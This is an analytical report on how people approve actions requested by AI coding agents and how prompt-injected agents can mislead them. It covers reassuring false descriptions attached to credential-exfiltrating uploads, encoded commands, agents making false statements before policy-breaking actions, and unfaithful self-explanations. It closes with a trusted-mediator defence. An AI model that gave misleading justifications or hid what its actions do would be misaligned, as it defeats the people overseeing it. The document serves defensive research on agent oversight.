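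The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because after a successful attack the agent's log would contain a command and a user's approval, as it does after ordinary use. The Hacker News points out that GhostApproval changes files outside the project, so the version-control tools developers use to review changes would not list them. A victim who later learned that a password had been stolen would have little reason to connect the theft with a request they approved weeks earlier.

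## What an explanation from a possibly compromised agent is worth as evidence

A user who receives an approval request usually can't tell whether the agent has been compromised. The description "Validate project configuration" could accompany a harmless check that runs entirely on the user's machine or an upload of the settings file. The user has to decide how much the description should change their estimate of the risk.

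### Why reassuring text can be worth nothing

An observation is evidence that an action is safe only if it is more common among safe actions than among harmful ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds of harm by the probability of the observation if the action is harmful, divided by its probability if the action is safe. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, however convincing the observation seems.

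An attacker who controls an agent can also choose what it says. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers supplied the exact wording of the agent's reply in about one attempt in ten. These attempts succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Most attempts combined several techniques, so the difference is weak evidence of how much dictating the wording helped, but doing so evidently didn't hinder the attacks.

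Attackers can also copy ordinary explanations, which are short and formulaic. Anyone can install the same agent and read hundreds of them. A harmful request can then carry the same explanation as a safe one, so the explanation doesn't help the user tell them apart. Users can't solve this by learning which phrases to distrust, because attackers would stop using those phrases.

A reassuring explanation can therefore have a multiplier at or near 1. Weng reaches the same conclusion and writes that an approver who trusts the agent's summary "has no reliable signal". In Weng's test, an approver of this kind accepted all 22 attack cases. This result illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because the agent was replaced by a program that always supplied a harmless summary, and the approver had no other information. Weng describes this baseline as intentionally weak.

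### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 approval requests are harmful and that all 200 come from compromised agents. Reassuring text appears in 98% of the harmful requests and 98% of the safe ones. Sixty percent of the harmful requests and 2% of the safe ones send data to an address the user has never dealt with, so this is 30 times more likely when a request is harmful.

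| What the person has noticed | Harmful requests that fit | Safe requests that fit | Chance that the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Reassuring text | 196 | 97,804 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Transfer to an unknown address | 120 | 1,996 | 5.7% (about 1 in 18) |

Reading the reassuring text rules out 2% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so the proportion that are harmful stays the same. This is true whatever the starting proportion. If 1 request in 20 were harmful, the chance would still be 1 in 20 after reading the text. The address raises the odds that the request is harmful from 1:499 to 30:499, a probability of 30/529, or about 5.7%.

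Even so, about 17 of every 18 requests that send data to an unknown address are safe. An explanation of why the agent needs the transfer would be most useful to the person here, but this is also when an attacker most wants to supply one. If the agent gives a good reason, and a compromised agent would give one just as often as an uncompromised agent, the chance of harm is still 5.7%. To judge the request more accurately, the person needs evidence the agent didn't write, such as their own memory of having asked for an upload.

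### Why alarming text deserves more weight

An attacker with complete control of the wording wouldn't choose an alarming explanation. If attackers had that control, an alarming explanation would suggest that no attacker was involved and that the text probably reflects the model's own reading of the action. The action could still be dangerous. If the agent writes "This will delete the production database", nobody had an obvious motive to invent that, so the person should take it seriously. Courts treat a statement against the speaker's own interest in a similar way.

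In practice, an attacker's control over an agent is incomplete, and some hijacked agents reveal the attack. In the competition, a judge scored each reply from 0 to 10, and many hijacked agents wrote replies that failed. A failing reply could contain an explicit warning or just a hint, such as an uncertain mention that the command came from a comment in a file. Some scenarios also required a persuasive false justification, so a neutral account of the action could fail too.

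Suppose, generously, that half of the 200 compromised agents in the example write something alarming. Reassuring text then appears in 100 harmful requests and 97,804 safe ones, so a request with reassuring text has about a 1 in 980 chance of being harmful, roughly half the overall rate of 1 in 500. Alarming text appears in the other 100 harmful requests and in 1,996 safe ones, so a request with alarming text has about a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, about 24 times the overall rate.

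That reduction isn't dependable either. Attackers can test different wordings on their own copy of the agent and discard those that make it reveal the attack. As they get better at this, the benefit of reading reassuring text approaches zero.

Someone who wrongly trusts a reassuring explanation may lose a file of passwords, while someone who wrongly heeds an alarming one refuses a safe action and loses some time. A sensible rule is therefore to let the agent's text count against an action but never in its favor, so that a compromised agent gains nothing by writing better reassurance. Anthropic goes further with its automatic reviewer, which never sees the agent's messages, partly because including them along with tool results made it perform worse in a test. As a result, the reviewer also misses any alarming text.

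The rule of giving an agent's warnings more weight than its reassurances has exceptions. An attacker might want the user to refuse something, such as a security update, or to reject a safe option in favor of a harmful one. An attacker could also cause so many false alarms that the user stops paying attention to them. These attacks seem harder to profit from than false reassurance, so it is still safer to act on warnings, but an attacker can manipulate them too. Whether people can follow the rule while answering dozens of requests a day is a separate problem.

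### When the agent is not compromised

The example unrealistically assumed that every harmful request came from an attack. Anthropic also lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions. For example, an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or wrongly think a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is its own. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch these mistakes and overeager actions because it had specific examples of them from internal testing.

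An explanation is valuable in these cases because the agent's error is a false belief, and the explanation states that belief. A command to delete a database shows only the database's name. If the agent adds "Remove the unused test database", a user who knows that customers rely on it can stop the deletion. An honest agent has no reason to hide a mistake it doesn't know it is making.

Suppose that 150 of the 200 harmful requests in the invented example are honest mistakes and 50 are attacks, and that the explanation lets the user spot 60% of the mistakes but none of the attacks. Users who act on what they read stop 90 harmful actions. The other 110 are mixed in with 97,804 safe requests that also have reassuring text, so about 1 in 890 of the requests with reassuring text is harmful. Reading the explanations nearly halves the number of harmful actions, but all 50 attacks go through, and their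 share of the remaining harmful actions rises from 25% to 45%.

A company that counted only the total would correctly conclude that explanations help, but it would be wrong to infer that they help against attacks. An agent's good record in normal use is little evidence that its explanations can be trusted when someone else is directing it.

Overeager actions fall somewhere between the two. In the customer-service test by Fayyazi and colleagues, agents made false statements only before changes that broke policy, so a reader who recognized one as false would have excellent evidence that something was wrong. But a false claim such as "booked within 24 hours" looks like any other justification to a reader who can't check the booking.

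### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Even an uncompromised agent may explain its own reasons inaccurately. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. Early studies found that explanations were often unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models that are now old and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

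*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the 2025 design on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints added. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The scoring method also affected the results, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

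That study scored the model's reasoning, which a person answering an approval request may never see. The description or justification in a request is more like the model's visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared reasoning with visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
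|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer left out the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in any of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B disclosed it much more often. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models usually mentioned it in both their reasoning and their visible answer, but when it was leaked or unauthorized information, they mostly mentioned it only in their reasoning.

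Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which is crude. Long reasoning has more chances to contain the word "source" than a short answer does, and a short answer to an exam question leaves out most things. Young suspects the omissions come from training that rewards only the final answer, not from an intent to deceive.

For an approval request, how often a model omits an outside influence matters more than why. If it does so two times in three, its failure to mention one lowers the odds that there was one by at most a third. In the settings-file example, the user couldn't conclude much from the agent not mentioning a file that told it to upload anything, even if the agent would normally be willing to say so.

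Some influences may be especially likely to go unmentioned. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A planted instruction that looks like useful project documentation is presumably more like a helpful hint. This result comes from one older model on one kind of puzzle, and the leaked-information result above suggests a different pattern for visible answers.

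There is better news too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its judgment of a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

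(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. At those scores, an observer who was right 70% of the time without explanations would be right about 73% to 81% of the time with them. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This difference is the best evidence that an agent knows something about its own decisions that an outsider can't work out, and so the best reason to ask it for an explanation.

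However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward pedestrians and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. Nobody had tampered with the model, and its first explanation sounded principled.

It isn't clear that newer models will solve this. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify small edits to an input that would change their own answer. Scores rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found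 no clear trend with size among commercial models, and Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its openness better than its size did.

These percentages are also less precise than they look. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. One objection is that the tests assume a stable link between a model's reasoning and its output, but the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.

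Most of these experiments involve exam questions or classification, not agents with a task to finish. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) studies a situation closer to an approval request, in which safety rules conflict with an agent's goal. As the pressure to finish grows, agents' explanations shift from citing the rules to justifying what the agent is doing. The explanations remain fluent but reveal less about how the agent decided. This can happen even when the agent stays within the rules. A sentence that gives an agent's real reason in one setting can be an excuse in another.

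### Asking the agent again

If a user asks a compromised agent to explain itself again, it will probably give a similar answer, because the planted text is still in its context, the text the model works from. A second answer is useful evidence only if a harmful action would make a different answer more likely. If a compromised agent and an honest one would both repeat their reassurance 98% of the time, the multiplier for the repetition is again 1.

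In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) found that misleading text can change a model's self-reports even without an attacker, and that telling the model to ignore the text doesn't reliably prevent this. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, the model also had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7, in a field much like the one that holds Claude Code's descriptions. One available tool did nothing, but its description promised to reset the model's internal state and relieve strain. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible.

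A useless tool with a neutral description had a consistently smaller effect, and almost none on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Szeider added an instruction saying that such wording was cosmetic and that the ratings should reflect only the task results. This did not suppress the effect in two of the four models. The study used only 10 runs per model in each condition, and rating strain is different from giving a reason for an action. Still, the wording of a tool's description changed what the models reported about themselves, and an explicit warning did not reliably undo the effect.

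Asking the agent again can help in two ways. The agent may change its story, which is a warning sign, though an honest agent's account can also vary by chance. The user can also ask a question whose answer they can check themselves. For example, they can look through the conversation to check the answer to "Which of my messages asked for this upload?", whereas "Is this upload safe?" may just get another reassurance.

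## How explanations affect what people approve

Giving an agent's warnings more weight than its reassurances helps only people who read the request. Companies that sell coding agents have published how often users approve requests, and researchers have begun experiments on what users notice and what changes their minds.

### What approval rates show

In its first post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a different period or group of users.

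Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. They may, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if 1 in 500 were harmful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which approved 713 of 720 requests in an illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use. It also refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. A reviewer can therefore approve 99% of requests and still stop most of the bad ones.

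Other behavior is better evidence of habit. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of its individual requests. Claude writes the plans too, so people do read and object to agent-written text in some settings. Plans are easier to judge because users know what they want built, and rejecting one often means asking for a revision. Users have also reduced the number of requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

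*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users run into more incidents.

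### Harm in manually approved sessions

Anthropic also reported that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, which runs without manual approval.

The two percentages come from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, so they are not shares of all sessions. Anthropic included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. The percentages cover harm rated 7 or above, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

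The flagging step makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode was safer. Something like this could happen if a blocked action in auto mode also tends to get a session flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or say what triggers a flag.

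Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in experience and in the work they gave the agent. And a session can count as manually approved even if the user's rules let some commands run without a request. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a person saw and approved each harmful action.

Anthropic's study of its own product can still be informative, since only Anthropic has these logs and they contain cases of serious, unrequested harm in sessions where a person was supposed to be in control. But Anthropic chose the sessions, the grader and the severity scale, and it published the result to justify changing Claude Code's default mode. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are a reason to run a randomized comparison, but they can't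 replace one.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command.

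Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). It blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases and allowed one that the tester had refused in 6. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command couldn't have harmed them. Some would have refused the same command on their own computer. It's also unclear how much of the fall from 17% to 5% comes from fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous request at random. The 13.6% is best treated as a low estimate for attentive professionals, though it may be about right for someone clicking through requests late in the day.

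Anthropic doesn't say whether the request included an agent-written description or, if it did, whether the vendor changed it along with the command. If a harmless description stayed above the dangerous command, the test resembled an attack. If the testers saw only the command, the test measured how often they read commands. Either way, everyone saw the same format, so the test can't show how an explanation affects approval.

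### Adding facts to a short description

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied what people saw. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests to approve or refuse, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

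Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people on each. The first showed a short description of the action, and the others added more facts.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
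| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw only the description approved more than half of the harmful requests. Approvals of harmful requests fell with each addition, while approvals of harmless ones fell much less. The last addition is the most interesting for explanations because it only combines facts already shown, yet people decided faster and made fewer mistakes. Its effect on harmful approvals is uncertain, however. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

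The linked statement is an explanation, but the agent didn't write it. Its facts came from software that recorded the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's account of them. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong statement of this kind could mislead people, but they didn't test one. Every interface in the study also included a description, so the study can't show whether people did worse with the short description than they would have with the exact inputs alone.

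*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The descriptions of the actions were accurate, used plain language, and named the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those beyond the task, from 20.6% for a public post about the user's travel to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a traveler may be glad of the call to the airport.

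Yan's participants refused about 60% of the actions they should have questioned, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% when they had only a description, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. These rates broadly followed the share of bad requests, which was 7 in 18 in Yan's study, 1 in 2 in Hossain's, and one in a whole session in Anthropic's. People who have just refused something may well stay alert. The studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess, but it is a reason to doubt that refusal rates from a short experiment carry over to ordinary work.

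Yan also found that fewer requests didn't make people more careful. Participants who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of those for actions beyond the task. The comparison is exploratory, because the rules determined which requests each person saw.

### When the agent's account replaces a check

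People who check an agent's work often start from what the agent says it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, one participant had the agent order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser window held only two.

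In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's final answers were correct. They found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. They took a sensible account of the steps as evidence that the agent had carried out each one properly.

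The third study tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation), but their accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With 12 participants, the small gain in accuracy could easily be noise, and the true effect could be positive or negative.

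Checking can also fail because people look in the wrong place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. Some ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied a lot.

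These experiments fit earlier research on AI advice. Hossain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the finding that explanations can increase over-reliance (accepting AI output that the person should have rejected) unless they make the output easier to verify.

### People working with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of deception by compromised agents. Each of its 303 participants worked through three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an email caused the agent to leak private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

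Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something, counting those who answered "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others (6.8% against 9.6%), but the difference could easily be chance. Among those who got an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% correctly described the attack.

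The alert's value depended on how hard it was to check the agent's work:

| Task | Noticed something, general warning | Noticed something, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with cited sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain that a person can quickly check a search result or the format of a letter, while a travel itinerary takes more work to check. Participants who got reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, as if the warnings proved that the system was protecting them.

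This study needs some caution because it describes three groups of about 100 people each but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so each figure for the interrupting alert comes from few people. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and the attacks succeeded nearly every time. That suits a study of people but is weak evidence of how often current agents would be compromised.

The participants were also judging the result of a job they had delegated, which is different from deciding whether to refuse an action. A person answering an approval request has an explicit chance to say no. They may do better than the participants did, or worse after many requests.

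### What makes an explanation help or harm

Extra text helped Hossain's volunteers, a log misled the person ordering food, and faster checking left accuracy almost unchanged. We can reconcile these findings by splitting the chance of stopping a harmful action into two parts.

Let *k* be the share of harmful requests that a person checks, and *d* the share of those checks that reveal the harm. If *h* harmful requests arrive, the number that get through is:

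*h* × (1 − *k* × *d*)

An explanation can change how often people check (*k*) and how often checking works (*d*), but not *h*. Anthropic's 13.6% is the product *k* × *d*, so it could mean that few testers read the command or that many read it without recognizing the danger. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked a lot, but their checks couldn't expose the defect, so *d* was low. Li's alerts got more people to check, and the gain was large only where a check was likely to work. The exact inputs and logs in Hossain's study gave people something to find when they checked.

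Whether someone checks depends on what they expect to gain from it. Checking is worthwhile if:

believed chance of harm × *d* × cost of the harm > cost of checking

In an invented example, approving a harmful request leads to 600 minutes of repairs, and a half-minute check catches 80% of harmful requests. A user who believes that 1 request in 500 is harmful expects a check to save 0.96 minutes of repairs on average, which is more than the time it takes. If a reassuring explanation lowers the user's estimate to 1 in 2,000, the expected saving falls to 0.24 minutes, and the user stops checking. But if a compromised agent wrote the explanation, the real chance of harm is still 1 in 500.

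If the explanation had also pointed to the exact part of the command that mattered, cutting the checking time to 0.1 minutes, checking would have been worthwhile even at 1 in 2,000. People who are short of time seem to weigh effort against suspicion in roughly this way, though nobody does the arithmetic at an approval request.

An explanation helps when it makes the action easier to verify, but it does harm when users rely on it instead of verifying the action. The same explanation can have either effect, depending on the reader. For example, a description of an unfamiliar command might help a careful developer find the right option in the manual, while a hurried developer might read the description instead of the command.

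Making a check easier helps only if the result would be different for a harmful action and the check relies on something the agent didn't write. For example, a compromised agent could invite the user to confirm that the configuration file has no syntax errors. The user would find none and approve the upload with more confidence than before.

Showing only the command, without an explanation, doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about coding agents and files, and 31 of them involved requests that showed a command without its effects on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so users have to take the time to read the script to check what they are approving.

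### The settings file again

In the example of the uploaded settings file, the agent could write several explanations next to the command, and a user could check some of them faster than others.

| Explanation | How the user could check it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Validate project configuration" | Read the command, which uploads a file | Harm, if the user stops at the description |
| "The fix needs a validated configuration" | Understand the bug and the proposed fix | Harm, because few users will do this |
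| "Sends `.env` to an outside address" | Find the file name and the address in the command | Help, within seconds |
| "You asked for this upload in your second message" | Scroll up and read that message | Help, even if the claim is false |

The last explanation is more useful than the second, even though it could be a lie and the second could be sincere. Few attackers would tell that lie, because the user could easily catch it.

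This also limits what better writing can achieve. An honest agent can learn to write the third kind of explanation, but a compromised agent will write whichever of the first two works better. During an attack, users benefit only if the agent can't control what the explanation contains, or if they check the command regardless of the explanation.

### The experiment that is missing

No controlled study seems to have compared people's approval decisions with and without the agent's explanation while the agent was under attack. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They note a wider gap in research on how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. Their participants said they weigh an action's risk, its scope and whether it fits the task, but the study didn't test those judgments against harmful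 requests.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) is the closest test of how explanations affect what people approve. The researchers showed approvers the same attacks described either by the compromised agent or by trusted software, and the approvers caught far more attacks with the trusted description. But the approvers were language models and simulated people, and the researchers state that their results aren't evidence about how often humans catch attacks. Hossain's study used real people and attacks but always showed a description. Checkmarx's informal test on developers had no comparison group.

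To settle the question, a study would need at least three versions of the same request. One group would see only the command, another the command with the agent's explanation, and a third the command with neutral text of the same length. The third version matters because any extra text, whatever it says, might distract people or push the command out of view. The researchers should take the explanations from real runs of compromised agents and let the attackers refine the wording, since invented ones might be easier or harder to recognize as misleading.

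Participants should be developers working on something they care about, with penalties for approving harmful actions and for refusing safe ones. Harmful requests should be rare and appear at random points among dozens of safe ones. Some should be honest mistakes by an uncompromised agent. If the arguments above are right, explanations help people catch those mistakes but don't help them catch attacks, and may make attacks harder to catch. A study that combined the results for the two could find no overall effect and miss this difference.

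Such a study would have to be large. If 13.6% of people refuse a harmful command with an explanation and 20% refuse it without one, researchers would need about 530 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person sees one harmful request. If removing the explanation doubled the refusal rate to 27.2%, they would need about 135 per group. Hossain's study had 20 people per interface, and Anthropic's had 1,053 testers but only one format. A vendor that can recruit a thousand testers could run the comparison by removing the one-line explanation from the request for half of them.

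## Describing the action from the action itself

A trusted renderer is software outside the agent that describes an action from the action itself, so the user can learn what a command does without relying on the agent. For the settings file, it would read the upload command and show the user the file and its destination, whatever the agent had written about validation. The principle comes from digital signatures, where the screen could also show something different from what the user was approving.

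### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature lets anyone check that a particular person's secret key signed a particular document. But the signer relies on a computer to display the document and apply the key. If an attacker controls that computer, it can display one contract and sign another, and the signature will still be valid. In the 1990s, researchers working on legally binding signatures used the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the displayed and signed documents match.

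Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argued that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle because the computer's integrity is extremely difficult to assess. Their method for making the display match the signed document works directly only for plain text in traditional ASCII characters (basic letters, digits and punctuation). Anything more elaborate needs a special language that defines the layout. In richer formats, a signed file can contain a macro that later changes what the file displays without invalidating the signature. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, objected to the slogan "what you see is what you sign" because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one of their possible representations. In practice, it therefore matters who chooses the representation.

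Hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, display the transaction themselves. Weng describes the details going straight from a protected chip to a trusted screen, bypassing the software that an attacker could alter. A protected route like this between trusted software and the person is called a trusted path. European payment rules have a related requirement, which Kodathala and colleagues use as a model for agents. The code that authorizes a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

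### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

In June 2026, Weng applied the principle to approval requests under the name Consent Integrity. The design puts a program called a mediator between the agent and the computer. It assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent produces, including the text it draws on the screen, and knows the whole design. The attacker can't touch the mediator or the channel through which it reaches the user. For every consequential action, the system must then meet four conditions:

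1. Truthful rendering: the user sees a description that the mediator computed from the action, with nothing taken from the agent's account.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes the facts that matter for security, even if the command hides them behind encoding. These are network connections and their destinations, running code fetched from the network, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the project.
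3. Trusted path: the description and the user's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
4. Binding to execution: an approval for one action can't be used to run another.

Together, these conditions rule out false summaries, padding, encoding and swapping. The agent can still give a false reason, such as claiming that the team uses the outside address for validation.

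### Why agents are harder than signatures

With a hardware wallet, the software on the computer is compromised and the chip is trusted. In an agent, the part that normally writes the description is under attack, so the mediator has to work from what it observes and treat the agent's account as suspect.

The mediator's observations are also hard to interpret. A payment is just an amount and a recipient, more or less, so a person can understand it after a little decoding. An agent's action reaches the mediator as a low-level event, such as a program starting, a file being written or a network request, and the attacker may have scrambled it. Even when a command isn't scrambled, it can be hard to tell what it will do, as with the request to run `python3 setup.py`. Weng calls the gap between the raw event and its meaning the core technical problem, and says that classical signing has no equivalent.

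No analyzer can classify every action, and compiled programs are the usual exception. Weng therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, relative to a given analyzer. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact the analyzer can soundly extract, and must mark anything the analyzer can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to prevent a silent approval bypass, in which a security-relevant action runs without the mediator showing the relevant fact or marking the action. Under this guarantee, a poor analyzer leads to many unexplained requests but never presents a harmful action as safe.

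### The settings file under this design

The table follows the upload through the mediator. The wording is illustrative, and the last column says which parts exist in Weng's prototype.

| Stage | What happens to the upload | In the prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The mediator stops the command before it reaches the shell | No, assumed |
| Analysis | Software finds the file name and the outside address, and may recognize `.env` as a credentials file | Yes |
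| Rendering | "Sends `.env` (may contain passwords) to an outside address", followed by the actual command and the address | Yes |
| Display | The user reads this on a protected channel, with "Validate project configuration" below it, labeled as untrusted text from the agent | No, assumed |
| Binding | The mediator stores a hash of the approved command and refuses to run anything with a different hash | Yes |

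A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. If a compromised agent got approval for a harmless command and then submitted an upload instead, the hash of the upload wouldn't match the hash of the approved command.

In the analysis stage, the prototype strips out padding and decodes scrambled text, repeatedly if there are several layers. When a command runs a script, it reads the script. It also tracks where files came from, so if the agent downloads a file and later runs it, it tells the user that the command runs code from the network. The analysis uses fixed rules, whereas some other designs have a second model write the description. To limit the number of requests, the mediator asks the user only if it finds a danger or can't inspect the action.

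The user in this example can act on the statement within seconds, and a compromised agent can't replace it with a reassuring one. But instead of requesting the upload, the agent could write something harmful into a project file for a later command to use. In tests, the prototype let some writes of this kind through without user approval. Weng intends the file tracking to catch the later command, but describes the tracking as heuristic. If the user runs the file outside the agent, the mediator can't detect it.

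### What the prototype caught and missed

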